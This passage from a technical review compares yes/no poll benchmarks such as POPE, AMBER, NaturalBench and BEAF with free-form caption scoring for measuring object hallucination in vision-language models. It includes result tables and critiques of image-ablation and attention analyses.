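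*Generating Accurate and Detailed Captions for High-Resolution Images* (2025) has GPT-4o answer POPE's questions from the caption. This should handle synonyms better than word matching, but it keeps POPE's short list of absent objects, so it misses any invented object not on the list.

### AMBER: both formats on the same images

*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models by having them describe 1,004 images and answer yes/no questions about the same images. Annotators listed the visible objects, drawing on 337 categories, and absent objects that a model might plausibly imagine. The 4,924 questions about whether an object exists all concern those absent objects, so a model that always said no would get full marks on them.

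| Model | Invented share of objects described | Descriptions with an invented object | Visible objects covered | Absent objects correctly denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 4.6% | 30.7% | 67.1% | 89.6% |
| Qwen-VL | 5.5% | 23.6% | 49.4% | 83.5% |
| CogVLM | 5.6% | 23.6% | 57.2% | 73.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7.8% | 36.4% | 51.0% | 71.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 8.8% | 38.2% | 52.2% | 80.2% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 10.6% | 39.9% | 52.0% | 80.4% |
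| LLaVA | 11.5% | 48.8% | 51.0% | 4.4% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 13.6% | 65.3% | 63.0% | 66.7% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 21.6% | 76.1% | 50.1% | 9.4% |

The rank correlation between the first and last columns is 0.80, far above the 0.2 for THRONE and POPE. But with only nine models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.95 and overlaps with THRONE's. Much of the agreement comes from the three models that describe images worst, and the correlation among the other six is about 0.5.

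The LLaVA row shows why a model's poll results can be a poor guide to how truthfully it describes images. LLaVA correctly answered "no" for only 4.4% of the absent objects, but about 88% of the objects in its descriptions were in the images. MiniGPT-4 correctly answered "no" for 15 times as many absent objects, yet a larger share of the objects in its descriptions were not in the images.

Wang and colleagues also found cases where yes/no scores and description scores moved in opposite directions. With a larger language model, MiniGPT-4 did better on the yes/no questions, but the share of invented objects among those it described rose from 13.6% to 14.3%. However, the share of its descriptions with any invented object fell from 65.3% to 60.3%, which agrees with the yes/no result. An extra stage of training lowered MiniGPT-v2's yes/no score and reduced its share of invented objects, but the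 share of its descriptions with any invented object rose from 57.6% to 67.4%. Only LLaVA-1.5 had both description scores conflict with the yes/no result when its language model was larger, and the differences were small.

### Training the same model with and without grounding

Finished models differ in too many ways to show whether a change that helps in polls also helps in descriptions. Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš (2024), in *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?*, ran a more controlled test. They trained models by the same recipe with and without grounding tasks, which teach a model to link words to regions of an image. Earlier papers had claimed that grounding reduces hallucination, mostly on the evidence of polls, which Geigle and colleagues call "an untested proxy" for hallucination in free text. (Li and colleagues' consistency check was a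 test of sorts, but a small one.)

One grounding task was to find the region that matches a phrase and to write a phrase for a given region. The table shows how this task affected a model built on Llama-3. The Objects365 poll uses COCO's 80 categories, while the caption score uses all 365.

| Images | Training | Poll accuracy, random | Poll accuracy, adversarial | Invented share in short captions |
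|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Without regions | 86.9% | 75.8% | 3.8% |
| | With regions | 84.1% | 79.9% | 3.8% |
| Objects365 | Without regions | 83.1% | 65.6% | 14.5% |
| | With regions | 76.1% | 71.7% | 12.7% |

Geigle and colleagues look at all the splits and models and conclude that grounding has little or no effect on hallucination in either format. Someone who reported only the adversarial split could claim a gain of four to six points.

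The region task lowered accuracy on random poll questions and raised it on adversarial ones for all four model designs, on COCO and on both sets of Objects365 questions. A stricter threshold for saying yes would have this effect, as in Chan and colleagues' attention experiment, but Geigle and colleagues do not report the yes-rates that would confirm it. If the threshold did move, that would give no reason to expect better captions.

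Geigle and colleagues trained on less data than most developers use, and they acknowledge that a benefit might appear at a larger scale. They also had to add 170,000 yes/no questions to the training data, because without them their models could write captions but did not follow POPE's instruction.

### Asking models about their own captions

The most direct comparison is to let a model describe an image and then ask it about each object it mentioned. Wang and Lai did this with LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B on images from COCO and AMBER. In the second step, they gave the model the image and the question "Is there a … in this image?" but not its own caption.

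The models answered yes for 38% to 56% of the objects they had invented, depending on the model and the images, and denied the rest. In Jayakumar and Thilak's run, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes for only 12% of the absent objects on POPE's adversarial split. The objects a model invents are therefore much harder for it to reject than the ones POPE selects by how often they occur with objects in the image.

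The probability of yes still separated real objects from hallucinated ones well, with an AUC between 0.90 and 0.95. To test whether this probability could improve the captions, Wang and Lai had the model answer a yes/no question about each object as it wrote. If an object's yes-probability fell in the lowest 20% of those for earlier mentions, the program went back and made the model write something else.

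| Model | Invented objects, before and after | Real objects, before and after | Captions with an invented object, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 422 → 204 | 1,232 → 1,176 | 49.4% → 29.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 313 → 84 | 1,212 → 1,165 | 46.0% → 14.8% |

These counts leave out CHAIR's miscounts. The program could not have removed that many invented objects while losing so few real ones if answers to yes/no questions were unrelated to the truth of descriptions. But the method depends on ranking the yes-probabilities, and the plain answers would have worked less well. To refuse 35% of mentions, the program had to reject anything with a yes-probability below 0.75 on LLaVA-1.5-7B and below 0.9999 on Qwen3-VL-8B. POPE would record a yes for many of the objects that Qwen3-VL-8B's cut-off rejects.

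Han, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*, report more reliable answers. They turned statements from models' descriptions into short questions and checked 100 answers per model by hand. LLaVA-1.5-7B was right 94% of the time when it said an object was absent and 97% of the time when it said one was present. For questions about attributes and relations between objects, the figures were between 74% and 82%.

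The 97% is hard to reconcile with Wang and Lai's results. In their COCO captions, LLaVA-1.5-7B mentioned 1,232 real objects and 431 invented ones. If it said yes when asked about at least 38% of the invented objects, at most about 88% of its yes answers could have been right. The samples differ, though, and 100 questions split among three types include few about existence. Wang and Lai may also have counted some real objects as invented because COCO's labels omit them.

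Han and colleagues used the contradictions to train the model to prefer descriptions that its own short answers supported. The share of LLaVA-1.5's AMBER descriptions with an invented object fell from 36.4% to 10.3%, and the model's F1 on AMBER's yes/no questions rose from 74.7% to 85.2%. The same training improved results in both formats, but these two measures don't show whether the descriptions also became less complete.

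### Why answers and descriptions differ

A poll question names the object, but a model describing an image has to mention objects without being prompted. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models that scored between 94% and 98% on POPE. They rewrote some of the questions to ask which objects were in the image. Across 117 samples, the object from the original question was in the image, but its median rank among the tokens the model might produce was 85th.

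Lan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model represents the object only weakly. A simpler explanation is that a picture contains many things and only one word can come first. Either way, a model that can confirm that an object is present when asked may never mention it when describing the image.

Naming an object in a question can also cause an error that the model would avoid in a description. In an example from Kaul and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 described a man hanging clothes on a line attached to a moving car and did not mention a traffic light. When asked whether there was one, it answered yes and added that the man was standing near it. A bias towards answering yes produces errors like this in polls but not in descriptions, which don't involve a yes/no question.

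The number of objects a model invents can depend on the length of its description, a factor that yes/no polls don't test. Geigle and colleagues' basic Vicuna model mentioned an average of 1.6 COCO objects in short captions, and 4.5% of them were invented. When asked to describe the image in detail, it mentioned 6.5, and 17.5% were invented. That is about 0.07 invented objects per short caption and 1.1 per long one, a sixteenfold difference for a model with a single set of POPE scores. The long captions also covered 80% of the labelled objects, compared with 59% for the short ones, so the short captions had fewer inventions partly because they left things out.

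Mistakes may also build on earlier text. Wang and colleagues found that invented objects in AMBER's descriptions tend to appear in the middle and later parts, and suggest that errors accumulate as the model writes. The same pattern would appear if the model described the obvious things first and then moved on to ones it could barely make out. Wang and Lai's results give some support to this second explanation. When they included the caption so far with the question, the AUC fell by only 0.006 to 0.027, so reading its own text did little to impair the model's judgement. This does not rule out a build-up of errors, because answering a question about a text is different from continuing it.

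Finally, a poll can detect errors only about the objects it asks about. When Kaul and colleagues rescored THRONE's descriptions using only the images and categories that POPE's method would select, the average F0.5 rose by 10.9 points. This selection excluded most of the categories absent from each image, so any invented objects in those categories no longer counted as errors.

Tests with fixed answers can reflect free generation more closely than POPE does. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) describes LongHalQA, a multiple-choice test in which a model picks the best description of an image or the best continuation of a description, and reports that its rankings of models largely match those from free generation.

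## Does a correct answer show that the model used the image?

A model can answer some POPE questions correctly from the object's name alone, without finding the object in the picture. On the random split, the absent objects come evenly from COCO's 80 categories, most of which are rare, while the present objects are mostly common ones. A program with no access to the images could therefore score above 50% by answering yes to "person" and no to "toothbrush". This strategy fails on the popular split, where all the absent objects are very common, so a question about a toothbrush can only have the answer yes. A model would have to learn that rule from questions built the same way, which is another reason to distrust the scores of models trained on POPE's format.

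A model can answer other questions from only a rough impression of the scene. If it recognises a street, it can rule out a bed and guess that there is a car.

*NaturalBench* (2024), a test designed to prevent such guessing, found that many questions in older benchmarks can be answered without the image. For example, common sense is enough to answer the MME question "Is there a black giraffe in the image?" For MME questions about whether an artwork exists in the form of a painting, 97.5% of the correct answers are yes. To measure the effect of such patterns, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 without images on half of the questions and answers from each of six benchmarks, which did not include POPE. When they tested it on the other half, it scored well above chance and sometimes matched a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B that they had fine-tuned with the images.

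To show that an answer depends on the image, a tester has to remove or change the image, keep the question the same, and check whether the answer changes accordingly.

### Taking the picture away

Some recent benchmarks include this control. *HumanVQA* (2026) repeated all 960 of its questions without the image, or with a plain grey one for models that require an image, and accuracy fell from 57–94% to 49–60%. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish benchmark, removes the image in one test and the question in another. When the question is removed from yes/no items, the model gets only the image and an instruction to answer yes or no, so any bias towards one answer should show directly.

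The most detailed tests of this kind for POPE are in *Seeing without Looking*. Lan and colleagues took 300 POPE questions, 149 of them about objects that were present, and ran seven models on damaged versions of the pictures. They blacked out the top half, then also the bottom left quarter, and then everything. In another test, they mixed the picture with 75% random noise. The table gives accuracy.

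| Model | Original | Half black | Three quarters black | 75% noise | All black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 98% | 86% | 80% | 71% | 50% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97% | 86% | 78% | 71% | 50% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 87% | 81% | 60% | 50% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 95% | 87% | 77% | 65% | 50% |
| Molmo-7B | 95% | 85% | 77% | 75% | 51% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94% | 87% | 76% | 72% | 50% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 94% | 89% | 80% | 54% | 57% |

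The last column shows that these models need the picture to do well on POPE, but they may still have expectations about what pictures contain. When Lan and colleagues repeated the test with "unknown" as a third option, four of the seven models answered no to every question about the black image, and two others almost never answered yes. "No" is the right answer for a black image, which contains no objects, but the scoring still used the labels of the original photograph. If a model always gives the same answer, its answers can't show whether it has expectations. Its probabilities might, if a black image left "yes" more likely for objects that had been in the photograph than for those that had not.

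Free-form descriptions can reveal hallucinations that yes/no questions miss. Qwen3-VL-8B answered no to all 300 questions about a black image, but when Lan and colleagues replaced AMBER's photographs with black images and asked for descriptions, 95.5% of its descriptions contained an invented object. InternVL3-8B and Molmo-7B scored zero for both invented and real objects, presumably because they named nothing.

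Another control replaces the image with a text list of the objects in it. *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that a model given COCO's object list this way scored 99.67% on POPE's random split. The paper concludes that most hallucination comes from the image encoder or the module that connects it to the language model. That conclusion is too strong, because POPE's answers come from the same list, so the model only had to find a word in it. Simple classifiers can also detect most objects from the language model's activations, so much of the information needed to correct the wrong answers does reach the language model.

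### Covering part of the picture

Lan and colleagues randomly deleted 75% of the image tokens before passing the rest to the language model. The accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B fell by only about three points, and the larger models they tried showed no steady decline.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. LLaVA-1.5 divides a picture into 576 patches, so deleting three quarters of them leaves 144, scattered over the whole image. An object that covers 40 patches has about one chance in 100,000 of losing all of them, and an object that covers only four keeps at least one about two-thirds of the time. The encoder has also already mixed information between patches, as Lan and colleagues note, so the remaining tokens contain some information from the deleted ones.

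Blacking out part of the picture avoids both problems. On average, accuracy fell from 96% to 87% with half the picture black and to 78% with three quarters black. Lan and colleagues consider these losses disproportionately small for the amount of picture hidden. But part of a large object can remain visible, and they do not report how often the black area fully covered the object in the question.

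The kind of error also matters. In the version with the "unknown" option, LLaVA-1.5-7B's hit rate fell from 92% to 78% and then to 61%, while its false-positive rate was 4%, 1% and 5%. Nearly all the lost accuracy came from answering no about objects that were now partly or wholly hidden, as a model that relied on the picture would.

They also take the "unknown" results as a sign that models rarely express uncertainty. "No" is a reasonable answer for a black image, so the noisy images are a better test of this. At 75% noise, Qwen3-VL-32B chose "unknown" 81% of the time and Gemma-3-12B 78%, but the other five models each chose it at most 16% of the time.

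### Removing the object itself

In a more precise test, Lan and colleagues edited only the object named in the question. They blackened the object's pixels in one version, blackened the whole rectangle around it in another, and used an image generator to replace it with something unrelated in a third. The table shows how often the models still answered yes. For comparison, the last column gives their false-positive rates on the sample's ordinary absent-object questions, from the run with the "unknown" option.

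| Model | Original | Object black | Rectangle black | Object replaced | Ordinary absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% | 4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% | 12% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% | 2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% | 3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% | 1% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% | 1% |

A "yes" about a blackened object is not clearly wrong, because the outline and the scene still suggest what was there. The same is true of the black patches that Li, Zhou and colleagues used. Replacing the object is a fairer test, because the correct answer is then "no". All six models still answered "yes" for at least a quarter of the replaced objects, far more often than for ordinary absent objects. With 117 pictures, each rate is uncertain by about nine percentage points, so the order of the bottom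 four models is not reliable.

Lan and colleagues used answer probabilities to measure the margin of "yes" over "no" on the present-object questions. It averaged 4.56 for the original pictures, 1.05 when the object was replaced and −0.14 for a black image. Replacing the object therefore removed about three quarters of the difference between the full picture and a black image (3.5 of 4.7 points). The object was the main source of support for "yes", which the title *Seeing without Looking* rather obscures. But the answer changes to "no" only when the margin drops below zero, and the rest of the scene was often enough to keep it above zero.

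The findings hold to varying degrees on other benchmarks. On A-OKVQA, accuracy with a black image was between 38% and 51%. The questions normally have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and the text alone evidently helps a good deal. Lan and colleagues nevertheless describe this accuracy as near chance. On MME, accuracy with a black image was between 50% and 56%. Blackening the rectangle around the object lowered the yes-rate on MME to between 20% and 45%, a much larger drop than on POPE, which suggests that the rest of the scene is a weaker clue to the object in MME's pictures.

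LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions of AMBER's pictures worsened gradually as more of each picture was blacked out, then sharply when all of it was. The model mentioned 49.4% of the objects visible in the originals when it saw the full pictures, 36.5% when three quarters of each picture was black, and 6.4% when the whole picture was black. Of the objects it mentioned, 7.4% were invented with the full pictures, 11.3% with three quarters black, and 48.3% with fully black images.

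### Scoring answers in pairs

A model that always answers yes scores 50% on a balanced set of yes/no questions, but it scores zero if it gets credit only for answering both a yes question and a no question correctly.

*MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) asks two questions about each image, one whose answer is yes and one whose answer is no. For each type of question, it adds the percentage of correct answers to "accuracy+", the percentage of images for which both answers are right, so the maximum score is 200. *NaturalBench* goes further by combining two questions with two images, so that changing only the question or only the image reverses the answer.

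A model that ignores the image and answers yes with probability *p* gets such a pair right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%. The table gives the expected scores of three strategies that ignore the image.

| Strategy | Single answers right | Both questions right for one image | One question right for both images | All four right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
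| Coin flip | 50% | 25% | 25% | 6.25% |
| One yes and one no for each pair of questions | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

On MME's scale, these strategies score 50, 75 and 100 out of 200. As the last row shows, MME's design lets a model that never uses the image get both questions right by guessing which object is more likely, and common sense could raise its score further. The only way to rule this out is to ask the same question about two images with different correct answers, because a fixed answer must be wrong for one of them.

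MME's questions about whether objects exist were also nearly too easy in 2023. Five models shared the top score of 195, and GPT-4V was in the next group, at 190. These scores are consistent with a set of only 30 images, in which one wrong answer lowers the score by five points. Chen and colleagues still report the combined score alongside POPE in *Mask What Matters*.

*NaturalBench* uses pairs of similar photographs whose captions the image-matching models CLIP and BLIP-2 confused. ChatGPT wrote questions that distinguished the photographs, and two people checked each answer. The English part has 7,600 combinations of image and question, most with a yes/no answer.

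| | Single answers | Both questions for one image | One question for both images | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97.5% | 95.0% | 94.6% | 92.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 75.0% | 73.4% | 55.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 66.4% | 64.4% | 39.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 67.3% | 43.8% | 37.7% | 12.7% |

GPT-3.5 without images stayed at chance even after fine-tuning on half of the questions. The published results only include models up to 2025, so they don't show how current models would do. Many of the questions also test comparison, direction or logic, which POPE does not, so the scores don't measure object hallucination alone.

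An image can affect a model's answer probabilities even when the paired score is low. *NaturalBench* also reports scores with the threshold adjusted for each group of questions, so that the model has to give different answers for the two images. With this adjustment, the share of questions that LLaVA-1.5-13B got right for both images rose from 38.6% to 86.2%, where guessing would score 50%. The images had usually moved its probabilities in the right direction, but not far enough to change the answer. For GPT-4o, the share of groups with all four answers right rose from 40.5% to 75.6% under a similar adjustment, where guessing would score one in six. Users could not apply this adjustment themselves, because it requires knowing in advance that two images have opposite answers.

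### BEAF: asking again after an edit

*BEAF* (Moon, Nam and colleagues, 2024) applied paired scoring to 500 COCO images from POPE's set and 1,727 edited copies, each with one kind of object removed. Software filled in the gaps, and people retouched the results to remove leftover shadows and fragments. The questions ask whether an object is in the picture, before and after the edit.

The main score, True Understanding, is the share of removed objects for which the model correctly answers yes before the removal and no after it. Moon and colleagues call it "ignorance" when both answers are wrong and "stubbornness" when the answer stays the same. Another score, "indecision", counts changed answers about objects they did not remove.

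| Model | Yes before removal | Yes after removal | True Understanding | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shikra-7B | 83.9% | 31.6% | 52.7% | 84.5% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 84.8% | 51.9% | 33.5% | 82.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 93.9% | 61.4% | 32.6% | 79.7% |
| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 96.7% | 72.1% | 24.6% | 69.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 96.4% | 72.2% | 24.3% | 74.9% |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 95.5% | 84.7% | 11.1% | 71.5% |

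Always answering yes would give a True Understanding of zero, and flipping a coin would give 25%, which is better than three of the six models. Those three models were still not guessing, because they changed only 5% to 7% of their answers about the untouched objects, while a coin would change half. Ordinary accuracy is a poor guide here because 68% of the correct answers are no, so always answering no would nearly match mPLUG-Owl2.

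LLaVA-1.5-7B's yes-rate of 61% after removal is close to the 63% that Lan and colleagues found after replacement, although the two groups edited their pictures differently. Some of the yes answers after removal may be right. Moon and colleagues used COCO's boxes to find what to remove, and COCO's annotators missed many objects, so another chair or book could remain in the background. Missed objects are unlikely to explain most of the 61%, because Shikra's rate on the same pictures was half as high.

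A model's True Understanding score only roughly predicted how often its captions included an invented object. InstructBLIP-13B did worst on both measures. But Shikra had by far the highest True Understanding score, and 77.0% of its captions included an invented object, compared with 67.5% for InstructBLIP-7B.

### Does attention show what the model used?

A more direct approach might be to measure the model's attention to the image when it answers. Jayakumar and Thilak did this for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the 3,000 adversarial questions. The image's share of attention from the last word of the prompt, averaged over layers 14 to 20 of the model's 32, was 0.0738 for correct answers and 0.0801 for wrong ones. The share was therefore 0.46 standard deviations lower for correct answers (Cohen's d = −0.46), contrary to the assumption that more attention to the image means better answers.

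They suggest that the model attends more to the image when it is uncertain. Their figures for each outcome support a simpler explanation.

| | Model answers yes | Model answers no |
|---|---|---|
| Object present | 0.0780 | 0.0783 |
| Object absent | 0.0833 | 0.0700 |

For present objects, image attention was almost the same for correct and wrong answers. The overall difference comes mostly from correct rejections of absent objects, which make up more than half of the model's correct answers and had the least image attention. Perhaps those images contained nothing that resembled the object. Attention is also a poor predictor of whether a single answer is correct. The published test statistic implies that a randomly chosen wrong answer has more image attention than a randomly chosen correct one only about 64% of the time.

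Even a stronger attention pattern would be weak evidence of what the model used. Information that a token receives through a high attention weight may not affect the answer. Earlier layers may already have copied the relevant image information into the question's tokens, so the last token can use that information while attending mostly to text. Averaging over layers can also hide a few components that have most of the effect on the answer. Changing the image and observing the answer avoids these problems.

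Lan and colleagues offer another internal explanation. They suggest that details of a particular object become harder to use because tokens from different regions become more alike in the later layers of the image encoder. This explanation fits their results, but they did not test whether keeping the regions distinct would change any answers.

### When is prior knowledge a fault?

People also use expectations to interpret what they see, and they are right to do so. The odds that an object is present after looking equal the odds before looking multiplied by the strength of the visual evidence. If 80% of kitchen photographs show a sink, the odds before looking are 4 to 1. A blurred shape that is twice as likely to appear when there is a sink raises the odds to 8 to 1, or about 89%. A clear view of the whole counter with no sink visible might be a hundred times as likely when there is no sink,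 which would lower the probability to about 4%.

By this standard, a model can reasonably answer yes about a chair behind a black rectangle, but answering yes about an object that an editor has cleanly replaced is a fault, because clear evidence should outweigh the expectation. The rates in these tests do not estimate how often models make this mistake in everyday use. On ordinary photographs, the same expectations would often lead to the right answer, since most kitchens have sinks.

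Relying on expectations is also a fault when the user takes the answer as a report of what the picture shows. A blind person who asks whether a kitchen photograph shows a sink already expects one. If the model's yes comes mainly from the same expectation, it sounds like confirmation but adds almost no information. The harm is greatest when someone is checking whether something is missing, such as a smoke alarm, because a wrong yes hides the absence they were looking for.
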